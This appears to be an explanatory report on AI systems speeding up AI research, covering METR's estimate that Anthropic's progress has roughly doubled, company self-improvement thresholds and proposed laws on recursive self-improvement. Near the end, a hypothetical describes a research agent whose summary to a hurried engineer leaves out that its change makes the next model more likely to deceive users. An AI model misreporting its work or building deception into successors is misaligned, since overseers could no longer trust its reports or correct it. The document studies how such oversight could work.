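Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of Anthropic's code before February 2025, when the company launched its coding agent, Claude Code. By the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality. Some of the code does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of 1,000. The engineer in charge estimated that the same work would have taken a person four years.

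Thomas Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimated how much more research gets done when researchers produce eight times as much code. He assumes that they used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps only with coding. In a common economic model, research output then grows as the square root of code output, so each researcher becomes about 2.8 times as productive. But AI may write longer code for the same job. If it uses 1.83 times as many lines, a rough figure from an earlier METR experiment, useful code has grown only 4.4-fold and productivity about doubles. Kwa settles on roughly 2.5, although some of his colleagues disagree.

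The speed test shows a clearer trend, because Anthropic gives every new model the same kind of task. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the script about three times as fast. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The size of these gains depends on how inefficient the starting code is, so they are no reason to expect a 52-fold speedup in a real training run. AlphaEvolve's 23% improvement to a piece of Gemini's training code is probably a better guide to the gains possible there.

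Claude had more freedom in the supervision project, which addressed the open AI safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score is the share of the gap that the method closes between the weak supervisor's performance and the performance the strong model would reach if it trained on correct answers. If the supervisor gets 60% of answers right and the strong model would get 80% right with that training, closing 23% of the gap would bring the strong model to 64.6%, and closing 97% would bring it to 79.4%.

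Two researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. A team of Claude agents closed 97%, using 800 combined hours of work and about $18,000 of computing. The comparison favours the agents, since two people working normal hours would have put in only about 80 hours. The method also failed to transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells. Still, the agents proposed and tested the hypotheses and shared their findings with one another, after people supplied the problem and the scoring rule.

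Only the next-step test measures research judgement directly. Anthropic collected 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher took a detour before getting back on track. Each model saw the work up to that point and suggested a next step. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session ended, compared the suggestion with what the researcher had done. It rated the suggestion better 51% of the time for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model of November 2025, and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview.

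Anthropic chose these moments because the researcher had done badly. In 127 other moments where the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If researchers chose well and badly equally often, the judge would prefer the model's suggestion about 42% of the time, but nobody knows the real proportion. The judge could also see that the researcher's choice had led to a detour, but not how the model's suggestion would have turned out, because nobody had tried it. The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative than either number because both models were tested on the same moments.

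Anthropic thinks people are still better than models at picking worthwhile problems, deciding how far to trust a result and recognising when to abandon an approach. It expects AI development to become largely automated while people continue to set directions and judge results. It thinks progress would still accelerate, because most advances come from trying many small changes and each researcher could direct far more of them.

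As Claude writes more code, human review has become a bottleneck, and Anthropic has given part of the reviewing to Claude as well. An automated reviewer reads every proposed change. Anthropic tested it on old code and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, the company's chatbot site.

### From replacing a researcher to doubling the pace

Anthropic also has to decide from such evidence whether a model has crossed a threshold. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of self-imposed rules, ties safety measures to these thresholds. In 2024, one threshold was a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. The policy also mentioned AI that dramatically accelerated progress, but it was easier to ask employees about the researcher.

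In February 2026, Anthropic argued in a risk report that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. It based this partly on a survey of employees about how they used the model. METR reviewed the argument and found that the survey showed little, because few people took part, the answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but based this on evidence that had appeared since the model's release. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic also relied heavily on internal tests and monitoring that the public could not see.

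METR also objected that the argument overlooked AI that greatly accelerates research before it can automate all of it. A threshold about replacing a researcher measures what a system can do, while the pace of progress depends on a whole organisation, including its staff, chips and procedures. Suppose a model can do everything a junior researcher does, but the company's experiments already use every chip it has. The model could replace the junior staff without speeding up progress much. Another model might be poor at choosing experiments but able to set up good ones within minutes once people have chosen them. That model might double the company's pace of research even though it couldn't replace any of the researchers.

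Anthropic has since made the pace of progress its test. As Cotra summarises the policy that took effect in July 2026, the company meets the threshold under two conditions:

1. It observes or expects overall progress in capabilities at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research.
2. The increase is plausibly due to AI automating research, and not to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

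This test detects acceleration that the older one would miss, but it doesn't count gains from extra chips, so total progress could speed up a great deal before the company met the threshold. Kwa calculates that if Anthropic had eight times the computing power and its researchers were 3.5 times as productive, its research could be moving about five times as fast when AI's own contribution reached a factor of two.

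Anthropic's estimates came close to the threshold within months. In April, it judged that Mythos Preview was "well short of" a sustained doubling due to AI. In its public risk report in August, it wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic considered a factor above two plausible, though it thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

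METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold, which is supposed to give early warning. In early November, Anthropic told investors in the filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

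### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

By then, METR had finished a much closer study of Anthropic. Between August 12 and October 29, its staff put in the equivalent of about two and a half full-time employees' work. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. They did not try out the unreleased models, but they learned when each one became available to most Anthropic employees, so they could place it on the same timeline as the public models.

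METR's published estimate uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR varied its other assumptions, such as how task difficulty is distributed, it got estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

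Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do. A slow stretch before late 2025 could also make the recent pace look more unusual than it is. However, the newest unreleased models made a lasting change look more plausible than a single jump. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a single jump at Mythos could still have explained the data from public models alone.

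Most of the team concluded that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled. They were confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this. They thought factors other than AI had played a large part in late 2025, but guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. Anthropic's researchers disagreed about AI's share. One told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now tried far more ideas, while another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

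Readers cannot check much of the most important evidence. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR reports that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", including measures of algorithmic progress, forecasts and details of possible bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details could help other laboratories go faster. Anthropic also withdrew a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety before METR had reached any conclusion.

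These gaps matter more because the published estimate, which ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, does not settle the question. The case for a doubling therefore rests largely on trust in METR's judgement. One reason to trust it is that, as Mowshowitz notes, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so they were probably not looking to confirm their own views. METR also disclosed that one team member had received a job offer from Anthropic during talks with the company. That person turned it down, and a colleague without the conflict reviewed their work.

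Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks its findings show that Anthropic has already crossed its threshold. This is reasonable, but other readings are possible because the policy compares current progress with the fastest sustained rate before AI helped much, while METR compares it with a period that may have been unusually slow. The threshold also depends on how much of the increase is due to AI. If AI supplied 80% of a doubling, its contribution on a multiplicative scale would be 2^0.8, or about 1.7, the figure Lifland and colleagues use.

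### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

A doubling of progress may sound modest beside the changes in coding. Cotra argues that AI must have sped up Anthropic's researchers by much more than a factor of two to produce it:

1. Better algorithms are only one source of progress, alongside more computing power for training. If each normally supplies half of the progress and computing power keeps growing as before, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the total. If algorithms normally supply two-thirds, two and a half times is enough. Cotra uses a range of two to three, because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.
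2. Finding better algorithms takes chips for experiments as well as researchers' labour. If both matter equally and AI adds only labour, doubling the labour brings only about 1.4 times as many discoveries. To make discoveries two to three times as fast, labour has to grow by the square of that, or four- to ninefold.
3. Faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner. After several months at the higher pace, each new improvement takes more work, so the gain in labour has to be larger than it was at the start. Cotra puts it at perhaps tenfold.

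She means it is as if every researcher could live through ten working days, doing everything at normal speed, for each day that passed outside. This is different from turning every researcher into a team of ten, since ten people rarely do ten times as much useful work as one.

The result depends heavily on where the calculation starts. If algorithms normally supply half of the progress, Cotra's first two steps turn the low end of METR's range, 1.3, into a 2.6-fold gain in labour, and the high end, 3, into a 25-fold gain. The result also depends on the model. In July, Kwa used a formula by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which AI doubles progress once it makes researchers only 3.5 times as productive. That formula doesn't separate training compute from algorithms or account for easy discoveries running out.

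Cotra supports her figure with reports from Anthropic staff, who said in October that the best internal model made them about twelve times as fast. But Anthropic collected these answers in informal Slack polls, where people voted with emoji, and METR treated them as very loose evidence. People are often poor judges of how much AI helps them. In an experiment METR ran in early 2025, software developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower.

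Anthropic's staff have more practice with better tools, so they may not make the same mistake. But their estimates have become difficult to check by experiment. When METR (2026) tried to repeat its study, many developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Those who took part had probably gained less from AI than those who refused. METR also could not reliably measure the working time of people who ran several agents at once. It thought developers were likely faster than a year earlier, but considered its data only very weak evidence of how much faster.

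### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI reports how often its agents finish the tasks that its researchers give them. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), the company announced that it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern" and aimed to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Interns usually work on tasks that someone else chooses and checks, so meeting the first goal is little evidence that AI can choose research problems, which an automated researcher would presumably need to do.

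Two months later, OpenAI published *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, which breaks down results by type of task. OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users. The median researcher used AI worth $2,400 a day at list prices, which would come to $600,000 over a year of 250 working days.

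These figures describe real work, but they cover only the tasks that people chose to hand over. A researcher who knows that an agent cannot design a good experiment will not ask it to, so the failure never appears in the data. As agents improve, researchers may also give them harder tasks of the same length. That would hold down the success rate, so the rise from 23% to 46% may understate how much the agents improved.

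The success rate also doesn't measure how fast OpenAI is progressing. An agent that monitors training runs at night saves people time, but the runs finish sooner only if it catches problems that would have delayed them.

### Checkable tasks and real work

OpenAI's figures look low compared with METR's latest results. A model's time horizon is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra have a time horizon of about a working week. The figure was about an hour in March 2025, and it doubles about every 3.6 months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that models usually match or beat the skilled people who tried METR's coding and optimisation tasks.

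By comparison, a 46% success rate at OpenAI on tasks of two to four hours implies a horizon of roughly two or three hours, or between a twentieth and a thirteenth of a 40-hour week. The gap is wider if the agent has to succeed 80% of the time. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) reports that the horizon benchmarks predict at that standard is 33 times as long as the one OpenAI observed for the same model, and 41 times as long in a similar comparison for Google. It also finds that OpenAI's observed horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicts.

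He blames the way people build benchmarks. Benchmarks need tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, so they leave out much of the messiness of ordinary work. Training favours the same kind of task, because developers reward models for correct answers, which is easiest to do in fields like coding and mathematics.

Naam discusses several objections, including that some of the tasks researchers gave to agents may have been impossible. If a quarter of the tasks of every length were impossible, even a perfect agent would succeed only 75% of the time, so it would have no 80% horizon. The comparison at 50% is safer, although it still mixes different models and different ways of estimating how long a task would take a person.

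METR's trend is also more reliable than its exact figures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a LessWrong post, reanalyses the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, turning a 40-hour horizon into about 17 or 92 hours.

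METR has started to test work that is harder to score. It asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its researchers considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The first result matters for recursive self-improvement because, in a laboratory without people, models would have to design the tests for each new generation. But METR finds that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks, so the weakness may not last.

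### What the companies stand to gain

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November, within weeks of METR's assessment, and evidence of fast progress may appeal to investors. But it also has a reason to prefer a figure just below two, because crossing its own threshold brings extra scrutiny and obligations. The difference between its public and private reports in August could reflect that incentive, or caution about an uncertain number. The company also had reason to be careful in a filing to investors, where misleading statements can lead to legal claims.

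OpenAI likewise benefits if people believe it has built a research intern. Its less flattering results are therefore more credible, since it has little commercial reason to invent a 25% success rate. Naam praises OpenAI for publishing such detail and calls Anthropic's redactions irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace soon.

Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR depends on donations and accepts no payment for its work. It does use free access and computing from the companies it studies, and it acknowledges that it could lose access in future if it criticises redactions. An independent evaluator that sees internal data only by invitation is still better placed than the public, who see a model only when the company releases it.

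### A feedback loop that still includes people

The evidence supports recursive self-improvement in the loose sense that Claude helps Anthropic build better versions of Claude, which can then do more of the research. The evidence does not show the fully autonomous kind that Anthropic's definition requires. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, although researchers described "signs of life".

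Whether the gains compound is harder to tell, since even a weak loop can produce a single speed-up. Davidson therefore treats METR's assessment as strong evidence that AI will soon automate the research, and only moderate evidence that an intelligence explosion would follow. He divides the loop into three stages:

- Better AI supplies more research labour. Davidson thinks this stage is much stronger than he used to believe, because a moderate rise in capability brought a large rise in labour.
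- More labour produces more research overall. AI has already roughly doubled progress without running into a shortage of chips, which rules out the most pessimistic views about bottlenecks. A shortage could still come later.
- More research produces better AI. Some recent progress came from new opportunities, such as training models by trial and error, and not from extra effort. This suggests that research pays off somewhat better than Davidson had thought.

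METR reported that it saw no bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the supporting analysis. The Washington think tank IFP reached a view similar to Davidson's in a report for American policymakers. It found good support for rapid progress towards automated research, but less understanding of how much that would accelerate AI.

This evidence leaves the question of AGI largely open. AECI measures performance on well-specified tasks, and Anthropic's other figures come from coding and AI research, so they do not show how well a model could manage a hospital, negotiate a treaty or learn an unfamiliar job. Cotra expects automated researchers to discover ways for AI to learn such things quickly, but neither company's data can test that yet.

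One of Anthropic's models suggests that research ability can improve faster than broader ability. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* describes a model in the August report that the company decided to use only internally. It scored only 1.5 points above the best released model on the AECI index, which is about a month's progress. But it scored far above Mythos Preview's 54.8% on a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers. Mowshowitz suspects that the index understates the model's ability because Anthropic deliberately left out many general skills that its internal work did not need. If he is right, a company can speed up its research without making its model as general as it could.

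## Rules triggered by AGI or by self-improvement

Anthropic's threshold is one of several rules that attach consequences to what AI can do or how fast it improves. The best-known rule about AGI was a contract clause that affected who got money and technology. Safety rules more often concern self-improvement, which companies usually test by measuring how much a model contributes to AI research.

### The AGI clause between Microsoft and OpenAI

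Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019 and received rights only to its pre-AGI technology. OpenAI's board would decide when the company had reached AGI. OpenAI's charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems" that outperform people at most economically valuable work, which left a lot of room for argument.

In December 2024, The Information reported that the companies had also agreed that OpenAI would reach AGI only once it had systems capable of earning about $100 billion in profit, the maximum it owed its early investors. This financial test protected Microsoft from an early declaration, because OpenAI was losing money at the time. But profit is a poor measure of breadth or autonomy. A company could pass the test with a popular assistant whose work people still had to check. It could also fail despite having a fully autonomous system, if competitors sold equally good ones cheaply.

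The companies rewrote their agreement in October 2025. If OpenAI declared AGI, a panel of independent experts would now have to verify it, as Edwards (2025), in *Expert panel will determine AGI arrival in new Microsoft-OpenAI agreement*, reported. Several terms depended on the panel's verdict, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* and the announcement that Willison quotes:

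- OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.
- Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first.
- Microsoft's Azure cloud would remain the only one through which OpenAI sold access to its models for use in other software, again until AGI.
- If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to build AGI before any declaration, it would have to stay below a limit on computing power, set well above the largest training runs of the time.

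Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including models developed after AGI. But if OpenAI had revenue of $50 billion a year and paid Microsoft a fifth of it, a verdict that it had reached AGI would still save it $10 billion a year. The independent panel reduced this conflict of interest, but its experts would not necessarily have found AGI easier to define. Ball and Cotra were not parties to the contract, but disagreed about whether Claude Opus 4.5 met OpenAI's definition.

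In February 2026, the companies announced that the definition and the process were unchanged. Two months later they amended the agreement again. Foley (2026) reports in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* that OpenAI may now offer all its services through any cloud provider. Microsoft's licence is no longer exclusive. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft now continue through 2030, up to a cap, whatever progress its technology makes, so a date has replaced a threshold that was very hard to measure. Under the published terms, declaring AGI would therefore no longer end the payments or the exclusivity.

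### Research thresholds at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a set of rules the company imposes on itself, has two danger levels for each ability it tracks. OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches the High level until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. If a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, even if it has no plans to deploy the model. One of the tracked abilities is AI self-improvement. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has two comparable thresholds. The table uses OpenAI's version of April 2025 and DeepMind's of September 2025:

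| Threshold | Measure | Level that triggers action | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI, High** | How much the model helps OpenAI's researchers | As much as giving each of them, in 2024, a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant | Strong security against theft of the model |
| **OpenAI, Critical** | The ability of a research agent, or the pace of progress | A superhuman research scientist, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
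| **DeepMind, acceleration** | The pace of AI progress when developers use the model | Substantially faster than in the past | Stronger security and a safety review |
| **DeepMind, automation** | Whether the model can replace researchers | It can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar total cost | Even stronger security and a safety review |

DeepMind carries out these reviews before it releases a model, and in 2025 it extended them to large-scale internal use of models with advanced research abilities. The extension matters because a company might never sell its best research model but use thousands of copies of it to develop the next one.

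OpenAI's framework equates recursive self-improvement with fully automated AI research, but neither sign of its Critical level requires the research to run without people. An owner could restrict a superhuman research agent to giving advice, and a laboratory could reach five times its 2024 pace with people still choosing the experiments. DeepMind more clearly separates what has happened to progress, which its acceleration threshold covers, from what a model could do, which its automation threshold covers.

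The companies also set their thresholds at very different levels. If METR is right that Anthropic's rate of progress has doubled, mostly because of AI, Anthropic may have crossed its own threshold. That doubling might count as "substantially" faster under DeepMind's rule, which gives no number, but it is far below the fivefold speed-up in OpenAI's rule.

The fivefold test is also slow. A generation that took 20 weeks in 2024 would have to take four, and OpenAI would need several months of data to show that the pace was sustained. After three months, the company would have built three new generations. The other sign of the Critical level, a superhuman research scientist, is supposed to give earlier warning. But *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a forum post from May 2026, argues that the framework never explains how such an agent differs from current models,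 which are already superhuman at some narrow tasks. The framework also doesn't define the safeguards that would allow development to resume.

The post's main objection is that OpenAI judges its own models. Outside organisations tested GPT-5.5 for dangerous biological and cybersecurity abilities, but OpenAI's report on the model named no outside evaluator for self-improvement. METR's work at Anthropic shows that outsiders can study the pace of research, although they depend on the company for access.

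OpenAI can act before it has proof that a model has reached a threshold. In cybersecurity, a separate category, it rated earlier models High, then announced that it could not rule out that a newer model had reached the Critical level. It based this on test results and expert assessments. A model can attempt a simulated cyberattack in a few hours, but its effect on a whole company's research takes much longer to observe.

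These thresholds are voluntary, but some now have legal weight. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. OpenAI (2026) published a separate document in May that applies parts of its approach to that law and to European rules, while keeping the *Preparedness Framework* as its foundation.

### Why safety rules test research ability

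The main reason to tie rules to self-improvement is speed. According to *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, from the AI policy research group GovAI, thousands of people now work on the most advanced AI, and automation could add the equivalent of millions more. If that compressed years of progress into months, safeguards built for one model might be useless against its successors. A model that could do a typical person's office work but couldn't help with AI research would not speed up progress in this way.

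A rule triggered by an AGI test could also take effect too late, because a system that falls short of AGI on Hendrycks and colleagues' ten-part test might still be able to run an AI laboratory.

Research ability is also easier to measure than general intelligence, though still difficult. A company can compare a model with its own researchers on tasks the company understands, and can track how long each new generation of models takes to develop. To test for AGI, the company would first have to decide which tasks count and determine how well people do them.

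Companies also test separately for other dangers. An AGI that never did AI research might still help someone make a biological weapon, and OpenAI's framework has a category for that risk. But separate tests can miss harm that comes from the breadth of an AGI's abilities. An AGI could put millions of people out of work without crossing any of the thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks or research.

### The Beijing statement

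The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, produced a statement in Beijing in March 2024. Its signers included the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao. One of several red lines they proposed is that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". This covers both exact copies and new systems of similar or greater ability, so it applies whether an AI rewrites itself or builds a successor.

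The wording is strict in two ways. It covers what a system is able to do, so under a literal reading, an agent that could retrain itself would already violate it, even if the agent had never tried. It also requires both human assistance and human approval. If an AI designs, trains and tests its successor and a person then authorises its use, that person has approved the successor but has hardly assisted in making it.

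The second condition could be loose or strict, depending on what counts as assistance. If supplying chips and electricity is enough, nearly every improvement cycle will meet it for years to come. If people have to contribute to the research, the statement would forbid a fully automated laboratory even if its managers approved every model. The statement does not specify which reading applies, but it is a nonbinding proposal of principles for governments to develop, so some vagueness is understandable.

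### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence. It would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Developers would then have to submit plans to the department before starting work and get its approval before releasing a system, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

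Despite its title, the *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would probably ban AGI too. Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. News reports and the sponsors' first announcement mention only systems that surpass people. The word "match" makes the ban much broader, because a system at the level of the median person, which Genewein and colleagues call AGI, would match human performance. Anyone who thinks, as Agüera y Arcas and Norvig did in 2023, that language models are already AGI could argue that the ban covers existing products. The bill also counts as superintelligence any system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, whatever else it can do.

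The bill addresses self-improvement in a list of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics", defined as those that "could lead to" superintelligence, as quoted in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). The first is the ability to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Others include a system's ability to modify its own functions, deceive people, hack into computers or help design weapons of mass destruction. The bill would make it illegal to develop, possess, fund or use a system with any one of these characteristics, even inside the company that made it.

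The phrase "recursive self-improvement" appears once in the bill, without a definition. The bill's two relevant traits roughly match the two senses of "self", since the ability to modify one's own functions covers self-rewriting and the ability to automate AI research covers successor-building. But a system can have either trait without improving recursively. An agent that edits its own prompt once has modified one of its functions, even if the new prompt does not help it write a better one.

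People who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". Criminal liability would cover reckless violations as well as deliberate ones.

Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that employees of several AI companies support the bill, but that it is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. In November, a day after METR published its estimate of Anthropic's progress, Casar posted "Ban RSI" on X. He then told a podcast that a narrower "skinny bill" against RSI should be a priority for the next Congress and might win Republican votes. When the interviewer asked how the ban would work, Casar pointed to the larger bill. But that bill does not define RSI, and a ban on RSI alone would need a definition, which is the hardest part to write.

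Representative Ro Khanna has announced a bill that includes a temporary ban on recursive AI, according to Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (2026).

### Separating routine development from RSI

Any such ban has to distinguish RSI from the help that AI has given its developers for years. On November 29, 2026, the head of Google DeepMind said RSI was already working inside Google, because earlier models had helped design, build and test the Gemini 4 series. A law that banned "RSI" without defining it might or might not cover that work.

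The Institute for Security and Technology, an American nonprofit, is trying to define a threshold for recursive self-improvement (RSI). In August 2026 it started a project with the Future of Life Institute, supported by an $875,000 grant (*IST Launches Initiative for Managing the Risks from Recursive Self-Improvement*, 2026). The project's staff report broad agreement that systems capable of RSI need a new kind of oversight, but no consensus on what kind. They plan to write guidance with developers and researchers.

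In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, project lead Krystal Jackson considers how to distinguish routine AI development from true RSI, and which configurations call for stronger safeguards. Classifying configurations as well as models makes sense because the same model can suggest code to an engineer in one set-up and retrain itself overnight in another. A rule based on configurations would also need updating less often, since it would not depend on which model was currently the most capable.

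*How to govern self-improving AI* (Ginns, Preston and Murray, 2026) defines RSI as a process in which an AI system proposes, implements, evaluates and integrates changes to itself or its successor, all without human involvement. If a person takes over any of the four steps, the process no longer meets the definition. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan also wants regulators to concentrate on this closed loop, which he considers a more important and practical target than superintelligence or the amount of computing power a model uses. He argues that delegating tasks to AI is a long way from RSI, and that people can stay in control without checking every task as long as the whole process has enough points at which they can intervene.

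The alternative is to regulate by degrees. An article from the Economic Observer, which appeared as 虎嗅网's *当AI开始自己造自己* (2026) on a Chinese technology site, proposes five levels:

1. Ordinary help with research needs no extra rules.
2. A system that automatically optimises towards a fixed goal must run in isolation and keep logs.
3. A system that forms its own hypotheses and changes its own structure needs limits on its resources, and outsiders must test it.
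4. A system that does most of the research needs a special licence and continuous audits.
5. Nobody may develop full RSI without supervision, and every experiment requires the highest level of security and a joint international assessment.

People would also have to approve every major change before it went into use, and no single system could control all stages of evaluation. This scheme doesn't require one exact boundary for RSI, although somebody would still have to decide whether an agent was at level 2 or 3.

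On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on Congress to forbid companies from using a newly trained breakthrough model for RSI research during its first 60 to 90 days, according to *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. This would set a minimum for what Ord calls the generation time. If every new model had to wait 90 days before helping to build its successor, no more than about four generations could follow one another in a year, or about six with a 60-day wait. Companies could still use older models in the meantime, so research would slow down but not stop.

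### One training change and one click

Suppose an agent at an AI company notices that a training method wastes computing power. It proposes a change, writes the code and tests it on 200 small models, where it saves 3%. The agent sends a summary to an engineer, who reads it for half a minute and clicks "approve". The company then uses the new method to train its next model, which will replace the one that runs the agent.

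The agent proposed the change, carried it out and tested it. The engineer approved it, and the company had already set the goal and paid for the chips. The rules and proposals treat this case very differently:

| Rule or proposal | What matters | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **The AGI clause, as of 2025** | A declaration by OpenAI and the panel's verdict | No effect |
| **OpenAI's and DeepMind's thresholds** | The agent's overall research ability, or the company's pace | One change is not enough to cross a threshold, and the click makes no difference |
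| **The Beijing statement** | Human approval and assistance | The engineer approved the change, but may not have assisted |
| **The Sanders-Casar bill** | The capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research | The bill would ban the agent if it has this capacity, with or without the click |
| **Casar's "skinny bill"** | Its definition of RSI | Unclear until Casar proposes one |
| **Ginns and colleagues' definition** | Human involvement in any of four steps | The process is not RSI, because a person decided whether to integrate the change |
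| **The five-level scheme** | How much of the research the AI does | Probably level 2 or 3, so logs or outside tests would be necessary as well as the click |
| **Amodei's freeze** | The age of the model | The freeze would apply if the agent ran on a breakthrough model less than 60 to 90 days old |

The institute's approach would require more facts about the configuration, presumably including whether the agent could have installed the change without the engineer and whether it could alter the tests used to judge its work.

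The engineer's click matters only under rules about how the work is done. The bill regulates what a system can do, so a company that carefully supervised its research agents would break the law just as much as one that left them alone. This is a weakness in the bill, but a company could satisfy rules that depend on the click with an approval that means very little.

If agents send the engineer 40 such changes a day and she gives each one half a minute, she spends 20 minutes approving them. If a proper review takes two hours per change, the company needs 80 hours of review a day, or ten full-time engineers. A company in a hurry would be tempted to keep the half-minute approvals. The engineer might then approve a change that saved computing power but also made the next model more likely to deceive its users, because the summary left out the second effect.

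Companies' own figures show how uncertain the boundary is. In September 2026, AI was responsible for 91.3% of the code changes at Google DeepMind, but only 11.9% of merge requests were "fully autonomous", according to 凤凰网. DeepMind uses that label when people gave instructions in fewer than three rounds and the AI did essentially all the work. The one-click change could therefore count as fully autonomous, although it is not RSI by Ginns and colleagues' definition.

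In September, Anthropic announced that AI had led 26% of its research and development work in August, up from 1% five months earlier, Fortune reported. "Led" means that the AI could complete most of a task from a general instruction, under human supervision. Work like the agent's training change is therefore already common, and a rule forbidding it would affect much of what these companies do every day.

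### Whether the rules would catch ordinary work

Reason objects that the Sanders-Casar bill would make the leading companies' current models illegal, including for people who use them only to write letters. The bill covers AI that "greatly" accelerates research and AI that can "automate" it. People can argue about whether a doubling of progress counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but today's models meet the "automate" criterion by the sponsors' own description. When they introduced the bill, they wrote that these models can automate research to build smarter AI.

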